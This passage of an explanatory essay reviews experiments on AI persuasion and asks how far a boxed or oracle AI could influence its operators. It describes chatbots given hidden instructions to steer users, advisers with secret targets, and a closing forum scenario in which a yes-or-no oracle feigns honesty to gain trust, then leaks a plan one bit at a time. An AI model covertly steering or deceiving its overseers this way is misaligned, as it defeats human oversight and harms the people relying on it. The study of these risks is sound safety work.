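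Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), with a margin of error from zero to about twice that. The single open conversation moved views about half a point (0.36 standard deviations). If the survey's question about paying every adult $1,500 a month had been a referendum, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

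The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured that conversation's effect immediately after it ended. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it when the covert effect proved so small. If the effect of the open conversation had faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would have been left after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

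The result was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. Exposure nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks, but 40% of the covert group never came across the topic.

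The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people whose chatbot had argued its assigned side at least once because of the instruction. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The arguments were also slight, as sentences naming UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

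Although the persuasion was subtle, members of the covert group were slightly more likely than others to say the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they did not trust it any less, and they used it just as much during the study.

A determined company could probably change more minds than the researchers did. It could train a model to persuade, which they did not do, or slant the sources that the chatbot draws on. Its users also wouldn't have signed a consent form warning them that they might see persuasive material. But the company would usually be trying to change firmer views, and it wouldn't be paying people to keep chatting.

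### Why large effects are hard to find outside studies

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments measure how persuasive a political conversation with an AI is once it happens, but that such conversations are rare outside surveys. They cite Anthropic's count of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for advice on how to vote. People who do raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their minds are usually the hardest to change.

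One explanation for this is that people have other things to do, and two sources support it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, including the price of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. That would be a useful but modest saving. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news whatever AI can do, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

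Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results, saying it was unclear whether people would sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI if nobody had recruited them. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose researchers worked on the experiments, also calls the real-world impact uncertain.

The effect is small but not negligible. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election, and people may give chatbots more chances to persuade them as they use them in more parts of their lives. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder. Velez and colleagues expect that either change would make the campaign easier for users and outside auditors to notice.

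A different objection is that both kinds of study look for the wrong thing. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the danger comes from relying on a good adviser. People facing a hard decision turn to whichever adviser has proved most capable, and that may come to be an AI. A false claim from it would then look just like its many surprising claims that had turned out to be true, so people would have no particular reason to be suspicious. Other sources might even seem to confirm the claim, if they too drew on the same AI.

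The field experiment tests this idea only weakly because participants had used the chatbot for just a month when the covert argument began. Those who trusted it moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021, but the difference could easily be chance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports some evidence that repeated contact can reduce influence. The models were more persuasive than people who were paid for success, but participants complied less over repeated interactions once they had found the AI to be unreliable. Long acquaintance may therefore strengthen or weaken an AI's influence, depending partly on whether the user discovers its mistakes. An operator who asks about an unsolved problem may not discover them for a long time.

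### The reader of a boxed system

The laboratory results, then, probably overstate how much a chatbot will change the political opinions of the public. They may not overstate how much a boxed system could influence its operators. An operator runs the system to ask questions on chosen subjects and read the answers, so the inattention that protected 40% of the covert group wouldn't protect an operator. The system's answer will also be about the subject of the question, probably at some length, whereas the covert chatbot had to slip a couple of sentences into a conversation about something else.

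The survey participant is therefore the closer match in terms of exposure. But the open conversation about UBI is also an imperfect model, because most people could tell that the chatbot was arguing with them, whereas a boxed system with its own aim would have good reason to hide that aim.

A shorter test that Velez and colleagues ran in July 2026, before the main experiment, comes closer to an operator's situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms; for the other half, it was told to present both sides. Like operators, the participants had to discuss the subject and didn't know whether the chatbot was taking a side.

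| What the chatbot did | Did people have to discuss the subject? | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about UBI for eight weeks | No | 0.03 |
| Argued covertly about social media | Yes | 0.17 |
| Argued openly about UBI in one conversation | Yes | 0.36 |

The social media result was five times the covert UBI effect and about half the open UBI effect. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, the researchers did not register the analysis in advance, and they compared the slanted chatbot with a balanced one, whereas the UBI comparisons used a chatbot that didn't discuss UBI. Still, it suggests that much of the protection in the main experiment came from people being free to talk about other things.

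Operators have some advantages over all these participants. They know the system is untrusted, they can consult colleagues, and they may lose a great deal by being wrong, whereas a survey participant loses nothing by leaving with a mistaken opinion of UBI. Their disadvantage is that they typically ask a question because nobody in the room knows the answer, while most adults have heard something about social media or taxes that they can compare with what a chatbot tells them. No experiment described here tested trained staff on a question of that kind, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Nor did any test a system far more capable than a person, the case Yudkowsky's games were meant to illuminate.

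Ordinary users can also stop using a chatbot. The people who sensed bias in the covert chatbot were less inclined to keep using it, and on the open market they could have switched to a competitor. But an organisation that built a boxed system to answer questions it can't answer otherwise has a strong reason to keep reading the system's answers.

Waiting before acting may help more. The effect of the slanted social media conversations fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 in three weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. An operator who waits a month instead of acting within the hour may shed more than half the effect of what the system wrote, provided the system has not written about the same subject in the meantime.

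## How advice shapes decisions without open persuasion

The chatbots in those experiments were trying to make a case. Most people ask an AI for help with a task instead, and help involves many small choices that don't look like persuasion. Suppose a town engineer asks a boxed system whether to repair an old bridge or replace it. Without stating anything false, the system can influence the decision in at least four ways:

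- It can name one option first. If the answer opens with a repair costing £2 million, the engineer may judge every other plan against that figure.
- It can leave something out, such as the possibility of closing the bridge to lorries.
- It can frame the question. "Repair keeps the bridge open for 20 more years" and "repair postpones replacement by 20 years" describe the same plan.
- It can settle details by default. A cost comparison has to cover some number of years, and 15 years may favour repair while 50 favour replacement.

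No answer avoids all of these forms of influence. Even an honest system with no preference has to mention something first, leave out most of what it could say, choose some wording, and fill in whatever the question left open.

The first figure or proposal people see tends to pull their judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call "anchoring". The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the altered prices swayed them as much as they did undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own professional judgement.

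### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested that assumption on 50 professional analysts, who each spent about an hour on a statistical analysis with Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

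The analysts worked for an imaginary farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and otherwise to close it, but had not said what it meant by productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each analyst had to make:

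| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating costs |
| How to estimate the effect | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that had signed up | All members |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
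| What to recommend | Expand the service | Close it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). An analyst could therefore end up on either side of the board's threshold without making a mistake.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

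On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, regardless of which was better. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

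The agent had an advantage because it usually spoke first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. The agent also rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

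Many of the analysts may have had no opinion to change. But when an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. So the agent did more than supply an opinion to analysts who had none. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not determine whether the analysts found the agent's arguments convincing or simply went along with them.

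### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference raised the chance of an analyst choosing the matching policy by 17 percentage points, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. It also seemed to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this too could easily be chance.

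The earlier decisions may have mattered more. Using only the coin flips for the first four, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it rests on 50 people at most, so the exact figure is uncertain. An agent that influences how an analyst measures productivity also influences the estimate, which largely determines what the analyst recommends. An analyst who ignored the agent's views on the final recommendation could therefore still be influenced by its earlier advice.

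Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side, and those who had followed its advice every time were as confident as the rest.

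People who left the agent out of their explanations were not necessarily denying that it influenced them. The question asked for reasons, not sources, and people who learn an argument from a textbook often repeat it without naming the book. But a supervisor who read these explanations to monitor the AI's influence would have found few signs of it. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

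The trial was limited to a single task with invented data, and although the analysts knew the statistical methods, they were new to farming. Just under a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis. Neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 would only reveal a large difference. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan of analysis after the first 17 participants had begun, so early results could have shaped it. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it matters more for the borderline effect on recommendations.

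The agent was also explicitly told to take a side, and an ordinary agent might argue less firmly. Even so, these analysts resemble the operators of a boxed system more closely than voters discussing basic income do. The analysts had relevant training and were working on an assigned question without an answer sheet.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Every option that Claude Code favoured in the analyst trial was defensible. In an experiment published in PNAS in September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could also lead people to options that were worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how the experiment worked.

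The 233 participants considered everyday problems, some financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and some emotional, such as dealing with a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each problem four possible responses, one designed to be the best and three designed to be worse in recognisable ways. For example, one worse product locked the buyer into a subscription, and one worse response to an emotional problem was to blame oneself. Participants rated the four options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

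One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden target among the inferior options. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points if the user ended up preferring the target, 50 for another inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim and also a set of established techniques for influencing people.

The advisers with a hidden aim increased the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points for financial problems and up to 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of users still called these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of problem. The neutral adviser's figures were 97.5% for financial problems and 87% for emotional ones, so users found one of the harmful advisers almost as helpful as the neutral one on emotional problems. An organisation that surveyed its staff about an AI adviser could get very favourable results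 while the adviser was working against them.

The influence techniques did not reliably increase the effect, so a filter that looked for known manipulative techniques might have caught the third adviser and missed the second, which was about as harmful. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, the 2025 preprint of the experiment, suggests that people were easier to influence on financial problems because advice about numbers seems objective. The preprint doesn't test that explanation, but if it is right, it would apply to many of the technical questions that operators might ask a boxed system.

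The problems were hypothetical, and the participants only stated preferences, with no money or friendship at risk. The advisers also had each user's personality profile, which an operator could withhold from a boxed system. Some users noticed without prompting that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. One of the inferior products did not exist, so some of the advice was probably false. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of order and omission as cleanly as the analyst trial does.

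### Summaries, suggested text and sponsored products

Other experiments have examined whether help that hardly seems like advice can influence people. *How Latent and Prompting Biases in AI-Generated Historical Narratives Influence Opinions* (2026) compared people who read GPT-4o's summaries of events in American history with people who read Wikipedia's account. Readers of the AI summaries expressed somewhat more liberal opinions afterwards, even when nobody had asked the model to take a side. Any short history has to leave out most of what happened, and what it includes can favour one interpretation.

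Autocomplete influences people as they express their own views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not remove the effect. Suggested text works partly as a default, since accepting it takes less effort than writing something else.

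*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found the largest of these effects, in a study of shopping. People chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% when a search engine placed them prominently. Random choice would produce 20%, so the search engine had little effect. Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, so this is weaker evidence about decisions people would think hard about.

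### When users ask for the influence

An AI can also influence people when they ask it to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers used another Claude model to rate how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and checked its ratings against human ratings.

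About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be around 76,000 severe cases daily. The severe rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type.

Anthropic found that these users actively asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it straight away.

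Among users who gave feedback, approval was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. It fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or drafts. It stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they still believed them.

*Who's in Charge?* measured the potential for harm and could rarely confirm what users did next. It also set aside purely technical conversations, on the grounds that this kind of harm hardly arises there, and found rates near zero for software development. Yet the analysts in the coin-flip trial were doing technical work, and their agent settled most of their choices. The findings are compatible because the study looked for compromised judgement, while the trial counted any choice that followed the agent's preference. A low rate of compromised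 judgement is therefore weak evidence about how often people's choices follow an agent's preference.

### Who intends the influence

An AI's influence may be intended by the system, by its owner or by nobody. Boxing is mainly a precaution against influence the system intends.

A system intends the influence if it has an aim of its own and chooses its words to achieve that aim. None of these experiments showed a system doing this by itself. Sabour and colleagues simulated this behavior by writing an aim into the adviser's instructions.

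The sponsored books are one example of influence that an owner intends, and investment advice is another. *KI kann Finanzentscheidungen massiv beeinflussen*, an article on the German news site inFranken.de, covers an experiment with 3,700 people and reports that an AI can help investors choose a fund or deliberately lead them to a worse one. A box doesn't protect investors from an owner who wants the AI to mislead them, because the owner also decides what the box lets through.

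A model can influence people in ways nobody intended through habits it acquired in training. The default history summaries are probably one case, and Claude's readiness to agree with distressed users is another. Herdagdelen and colleagues found a third when they ran their agent with no assigned preferences. It chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five two-option decisions allow 32 combinations, so an agent picking at random would choose any particular one about 3% of the time.

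A habit like that can have a larger total effect than a deliberate campaign because it pushes everyone who uses the model in the same direction. If 20 teams working separately all measured productivity per hectare, a reader might treat their agreement as 20 pieces of evidence when it came mostly from one model. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that the researchers warned about this kind of false consensus and the risk that it could make AI safety reviews less independent.

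A box acts on an AI's messages, so it treats all three kinds of influence alike when they produce the same message. Suppose an agent writes, "I would measure yield per hectare." The agent may have a hidden goal that a high estimate would serve, its owner may sell fertiliser, or it may have seen that measure most often in training. The box would let the sentence through in each case, and the analyst reading it couldn't tell which explanation was true.

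Restricting the output doesn't separate the three kinds of influence either. Shortening or delaying the agent's answers weakens hostile, commercial and accidental recommendations alike. Even very short answers might not help much, because the agent could convey its preferences on the four analytical decisions in four one-bit answers.

People outside the box have better ways to tell the sources apart. An auditor with access can read an owner's hidden instructions, and researchers can find a model's habits by running it many times on the same question, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did. A system with its own aim is harder to identify, because it might behave differently once it recognises the test.

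### When following the advice is reasonable

A good reply to much of this is that people follow advice because it helps them. Someone who resisted all influence from a competent adviser would often do worse work.

The analyst trial provides some evidence for this view. In it, 50 analysts used the agent and 11 did the same task without AI. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, which would be six of the 11 and three of the 50. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. It seems sensible for an analyst to let the agent choose between two defensible measures if using it helps them avoid a serious error and finish sooner.

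However, 新智元 reports that the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation as well. Eleven people are also too few for a precise estimate.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) offers firmer evidence, from a trial that assigned people at random. It tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as possible scams. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate than the control group's. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the task has right answers, so anyone can check the verdicts against them.

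Experts sometimes give AI advice too little weight. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors judged whether patients had a urinary tract infection. The doctors changed their estimates less in response to an AI diagnosis than to an equally informative rapid test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had earlier found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The researchers concluded that it was usually better to give a case to either the AI or a person than to have them work together.

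So experts don't automatically defer to AI. The Danish doctors and the radiologists had long experience with such decisions, whereas the analysts were new to farming and had to choose between options with no correct answer. That may explain why the analysts were much easier to influence, though no experiment has compared these situations directly.

The benefits also depend on how people use the help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while working through a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the link between delegation and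 invalid solutions may exist because weaker participants delegated more.

The case for deference is strongest when people can check the adviser's record, as with scam emails. It is weaker for the decisions that the coin flips controlled. If an agent writes correct code, an analyst has good reason to trust its code, but not much reason to adopt its view on whether a large farm should count for more than a small one, because that depends on what the cooperative wants. In the trial, the same agent supplied both the code and the view, and the analysts could easily have trusted the view because they trusted the code.

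The cooperative's board could not see this in the finished report. KIberblick notes that organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement. A board that hired an analyst partly to get a second opinion on an AI's advice might receive the AI's opinion again under the analyst's name.

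## Limiting how much the AI can say

An AI can influence decisions through the order, wording and omissions of its advice, but it has fewer ways to do this if its operators limit how much it can write. They might restrict an oracle AI to short messages or a fixed list of answers. The strictest version in *Thinking inside the box* permits only "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

Under this limit, the town engineer deciding whether to repair or replace a bridge would have to ask something like "Is repair cheaper than replacement over 30 years?" and would get one word back. The system could choose only which word to send. It could not open with a low figure, and the engineer would already have framed the choice and picked the number of years when writing the question.

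Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves raised the objection that a run of "undetermined" answers can still steer research. Suppose a laboratory asks about twelve possible treatments for a disease, and the system answers "yes" to one and "undetermined" to the rest. The laboratory will probably fund that one, even if the system could have said "yes" to several others. A false "no" is risky for a system with an aim of its own, because an experiment may show that the answer was false, but it is much harder to show that the system had worked out an answer and withheld it.

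Readers react to an AI's uncertainty. In the experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people saw ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. When the verdict on a false headline was "unsure", they became more inclined to believe and share it. ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines but gave "unsure" verdicts on most true ones, so "unsure" was weak evidence that a headline was true, and readers may have treated it that way.

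Withholding some answers can also change how readily people accept the others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on all of them or abstained on some. The researchers picked the abstentions at random, told participants that the AI advised selectively, and kept the quality of the advice the same. People who considered themselves financially expert accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while people who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. The operators of a boxed system would probably resemble the confident group, so an occasional "undetermined" might make them more likely to accept the system's other answers.

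### Counting the bits

Output limits can be compared by how many different messages they allow. A choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits. One yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice among "yes", "no" and "undetermined" carries about 1.58. If every word of a 50-word reply were a free choice from a vocabulary of 1,000, the reply would carry about 500 bits. A real reply of that length carries fewer because each word limits what can follow it, but still far more than one bit.

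Answers also combine, so ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, each of which may lead the reader to do something different.

The following illustration is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it puts a ceiling on what a system could gain from choosing among those sequences. Suppose the system has an aim, and each possible sequence would lead, through what the readers do next, to an outcome worth a certain amount to it. Treat these values as independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a spread, or standard deviation, of s. A system that answered without regard to its aim would get zero on average. A system that foresaw every outcome and sent the best sequence would get the largest of the N draws, M. For any positive number t,

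exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t × M)] ≤ N × exp(t²s²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln N)/s, which gives the tightest result, leads to

E[M] ≤ s√(2 ln N).

| Permitted output | Possible sequences (N) | Bits | Ceiling on the average gain |
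|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 | 1.18s |
| One answer from three options | 3 | 1.58 | 1.48s |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 | 3.72s |
| Ten answers from three options | 59,049 | 15.85 | 4.69s |

The ceiling is loose when N is small. For one yes-or-no answer the exact average gain is s/√π, or 0.56s.

Allowing the system fewer bits lowers the ceiling on its gain, but only with the square root of the number of bits, so cutting ten bits to one lowers the ceiling to about a third. The ceiling is directly proportional to the stakes s. Suppose the system's gain is measured in pounds and its operators ask ten questions about watering a park, where the outcomes have a spread of £1,000. The system can gain at most £3,720 on average. If they instead ask one question about a major investment, with a spread of £1 million, it gains £560,000, which is 150 times that maximum from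 a tenth of the output. Operators who save their one permitted question for the most important decision may therefore expose themselves to more influence than operators who ask freely about trivial matters.

Some of the assumptions overstate what the system can gain, since no real system foresees every outcome and no real reader acts on every answer. The bell curve can understate the gain because it makes extreme outcomes rare. If one of the 1,024 sequences would get the system released, that sequence could be worth far more to the system than the formula allows. The independence assumption matters least, because the ceiling holds without it.

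### When one bit is enough

An honest one-bit message can persuade a perfectly rational reader. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to rule correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the result honestly.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants. If an investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with a test that comes back "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. After a "guilty" result, the chance of guilt is exactly one half, which in this model is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor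 designed the test to get this result.

A boxed system would be in the prosecutor's position if it could choose the threshold between "yes" and "no". If operators ask whether a compound is safe, the system has to treat some level of risk as acceptable, and the operators see only a one-word answer. They would also know less than the judge, who knows exactly how often the test returns a false "guilty". Operators can reduce this power by stating the threshold in the question, for instance by asking whether the compound would harm more than one patient in 10,000.

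Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, studied a persuader who can use only k different messages. The limit does not hurt the persuader if k is at least the number of actions open to the reader or the number of possible states of the world, whichever is smaller. The judge can only convict or acquit, so the prosecutor does as well with two messages as with more. By the same reasoning, limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers offers no protection against this kind of persuasion when its operators face a yes-or-no decision.

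An output limit can protect people when they have more options to choose from. Aybas and Turkel prove that going from k messages to k + 1 raises the persuader's payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). Going from two messages to three could at most triple the payoff, while going from 21 to 22 could add at most a tenth. So one message more or less can matter much only when the limit is very tight.

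Spreading the questions out does not solve the problem. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) uses the capacity of a channel to derive an upper bound on a persuader's payoff. It also shows that a persuader facing many copies of the same persuasion problem can get arbitrarily close to that bound by coordinating its messages across all of them. For the bound to be useful, an operator has to count bits over the whole series of questions, because a limit on each answer still lets the total grow.

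### Short messages from a skilled persuader

Judges in economic models reason perfectly, unlike real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the best measurement of how shorter messages affect real readers. It covers four experiments conducted between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in total.

The first three experiments measured opinion change much as the 2025 political experiments did, using ten positions on UK policy and a comparison group that chatted about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

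The human persuaders included 19 professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters (four of them former world champions), and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and it beat every other group by more.

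The researchers then tried to close the gap by training the debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also slowed the AI's replies to about 92 seconds and limited them to roughly the length of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Opinion change against the comparison group, in points |
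|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

The debaters' gain from coaching could easily be due to chance, and the unrestricted AI still led them by 4.1 points. The restricted AI's lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The restriction took away the AI's advantage over experts, but the AI kept most of its influence. Its effect on opinions fell by about 30%, from 13.9 points to 9.7. The amount of text it wrote fell by more than 80%, from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350. These word counts are estimates based on words per message and the average number of exchanges.

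The 30% drop in persuasion probably came from the loss of information. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and persuasion rose with the number of claims, as it had in the 2025 experiments. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to think the persuader had made things up. A word limit therefore gives readers fewer claims to judge, but it does not make them better at judging the remaining ones.

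The researchers changed length and speed together, so nobody can tell which mattered. The models followed length instructions only loosely, some writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to reset the target every day to get the right average. An operator who needs a firm limit would have to enforce it outside the model, by cutting off the text.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The experiment did not include a restricted AI. In the earlier petition experiments, arguing from facts was the weakest strategy for getting signatures, so a limit that works by removing facts might reduce the AI's effect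 on what people do less than its effect on what they think.

The AI's effect shrank more over time than it did under the restriction. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, a loss of about 85%.

### Verdicts without reasons

An AI system can still make an argument in fifty-five words. An operator can prevent this by only letting the system choose from a list, which should greatly reduce its influence if arguments are what persuade people.

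AI advice seems to influence some decisions even when it comes without reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against. Some saw ChatGPT's full answer, while others saw only the sentence containing the verdict. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

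When ChatGPT included an argument with its advice, 70% of people thought pushing was right if it had advised pushing, and 27% if it had advised against it. When it gave only a verdict, the figures were 77% and 23%. The verdict alone was at least as influential as the verdict with an argument, and the small difference could be chance. This was so even though those who followed the advice found it less plausible without an argument. Krügel and his co-authors think people were glad of any way out of a painful dilemma, since the results were similar when the advice came from an unnamed "moral advisor". The dilemma was imaginary, and judging it took about five minutes, so people may resist advice more when the decision has real consequences for them.

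Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found the same pattern in a more ordinary decision. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choice. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation, which made no detectable difference.

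About a fifth of the Korean employees changed nothing, and the rest moved only about halfway toward the recommendation. Even so, the recommendation that someone happened to receive changed how much risk they took on, although it was just a column of percentages with no supporting argument.

These results are consistent with the debating experiments if arguments and verdicts persuade people in different ways. To change someone's opinion of a public policy, a persuader has to give reasons, and can give more of them in more messages. Someone facing a hard choice with no clear right answer may only want to know which option the adviser would take. No experiment has compared the two situations directly. But operators usually consult a boxed system because they are unsure, as the pension savers probably were, so a length limit may protect them less than it protected people discussing politics.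 The analysts in the coin-flip trial faced this kind of decision, with two options, so one bit was enough to convey a preference.

### Could a yes-or-no oracle still be dangerous?

People who discuss oracles on AI safety forums sometimes argue that even a yes-or-no system could cause a catastrophe. In their scenario, a superintelligent oracle answers truthfully until its operators trust it. It then works out a procedure that would achieve its own goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, so the oracle can give it to the operators one yes-or-no answer at a time. The operators carry out the plan because they can't see it as a whole.

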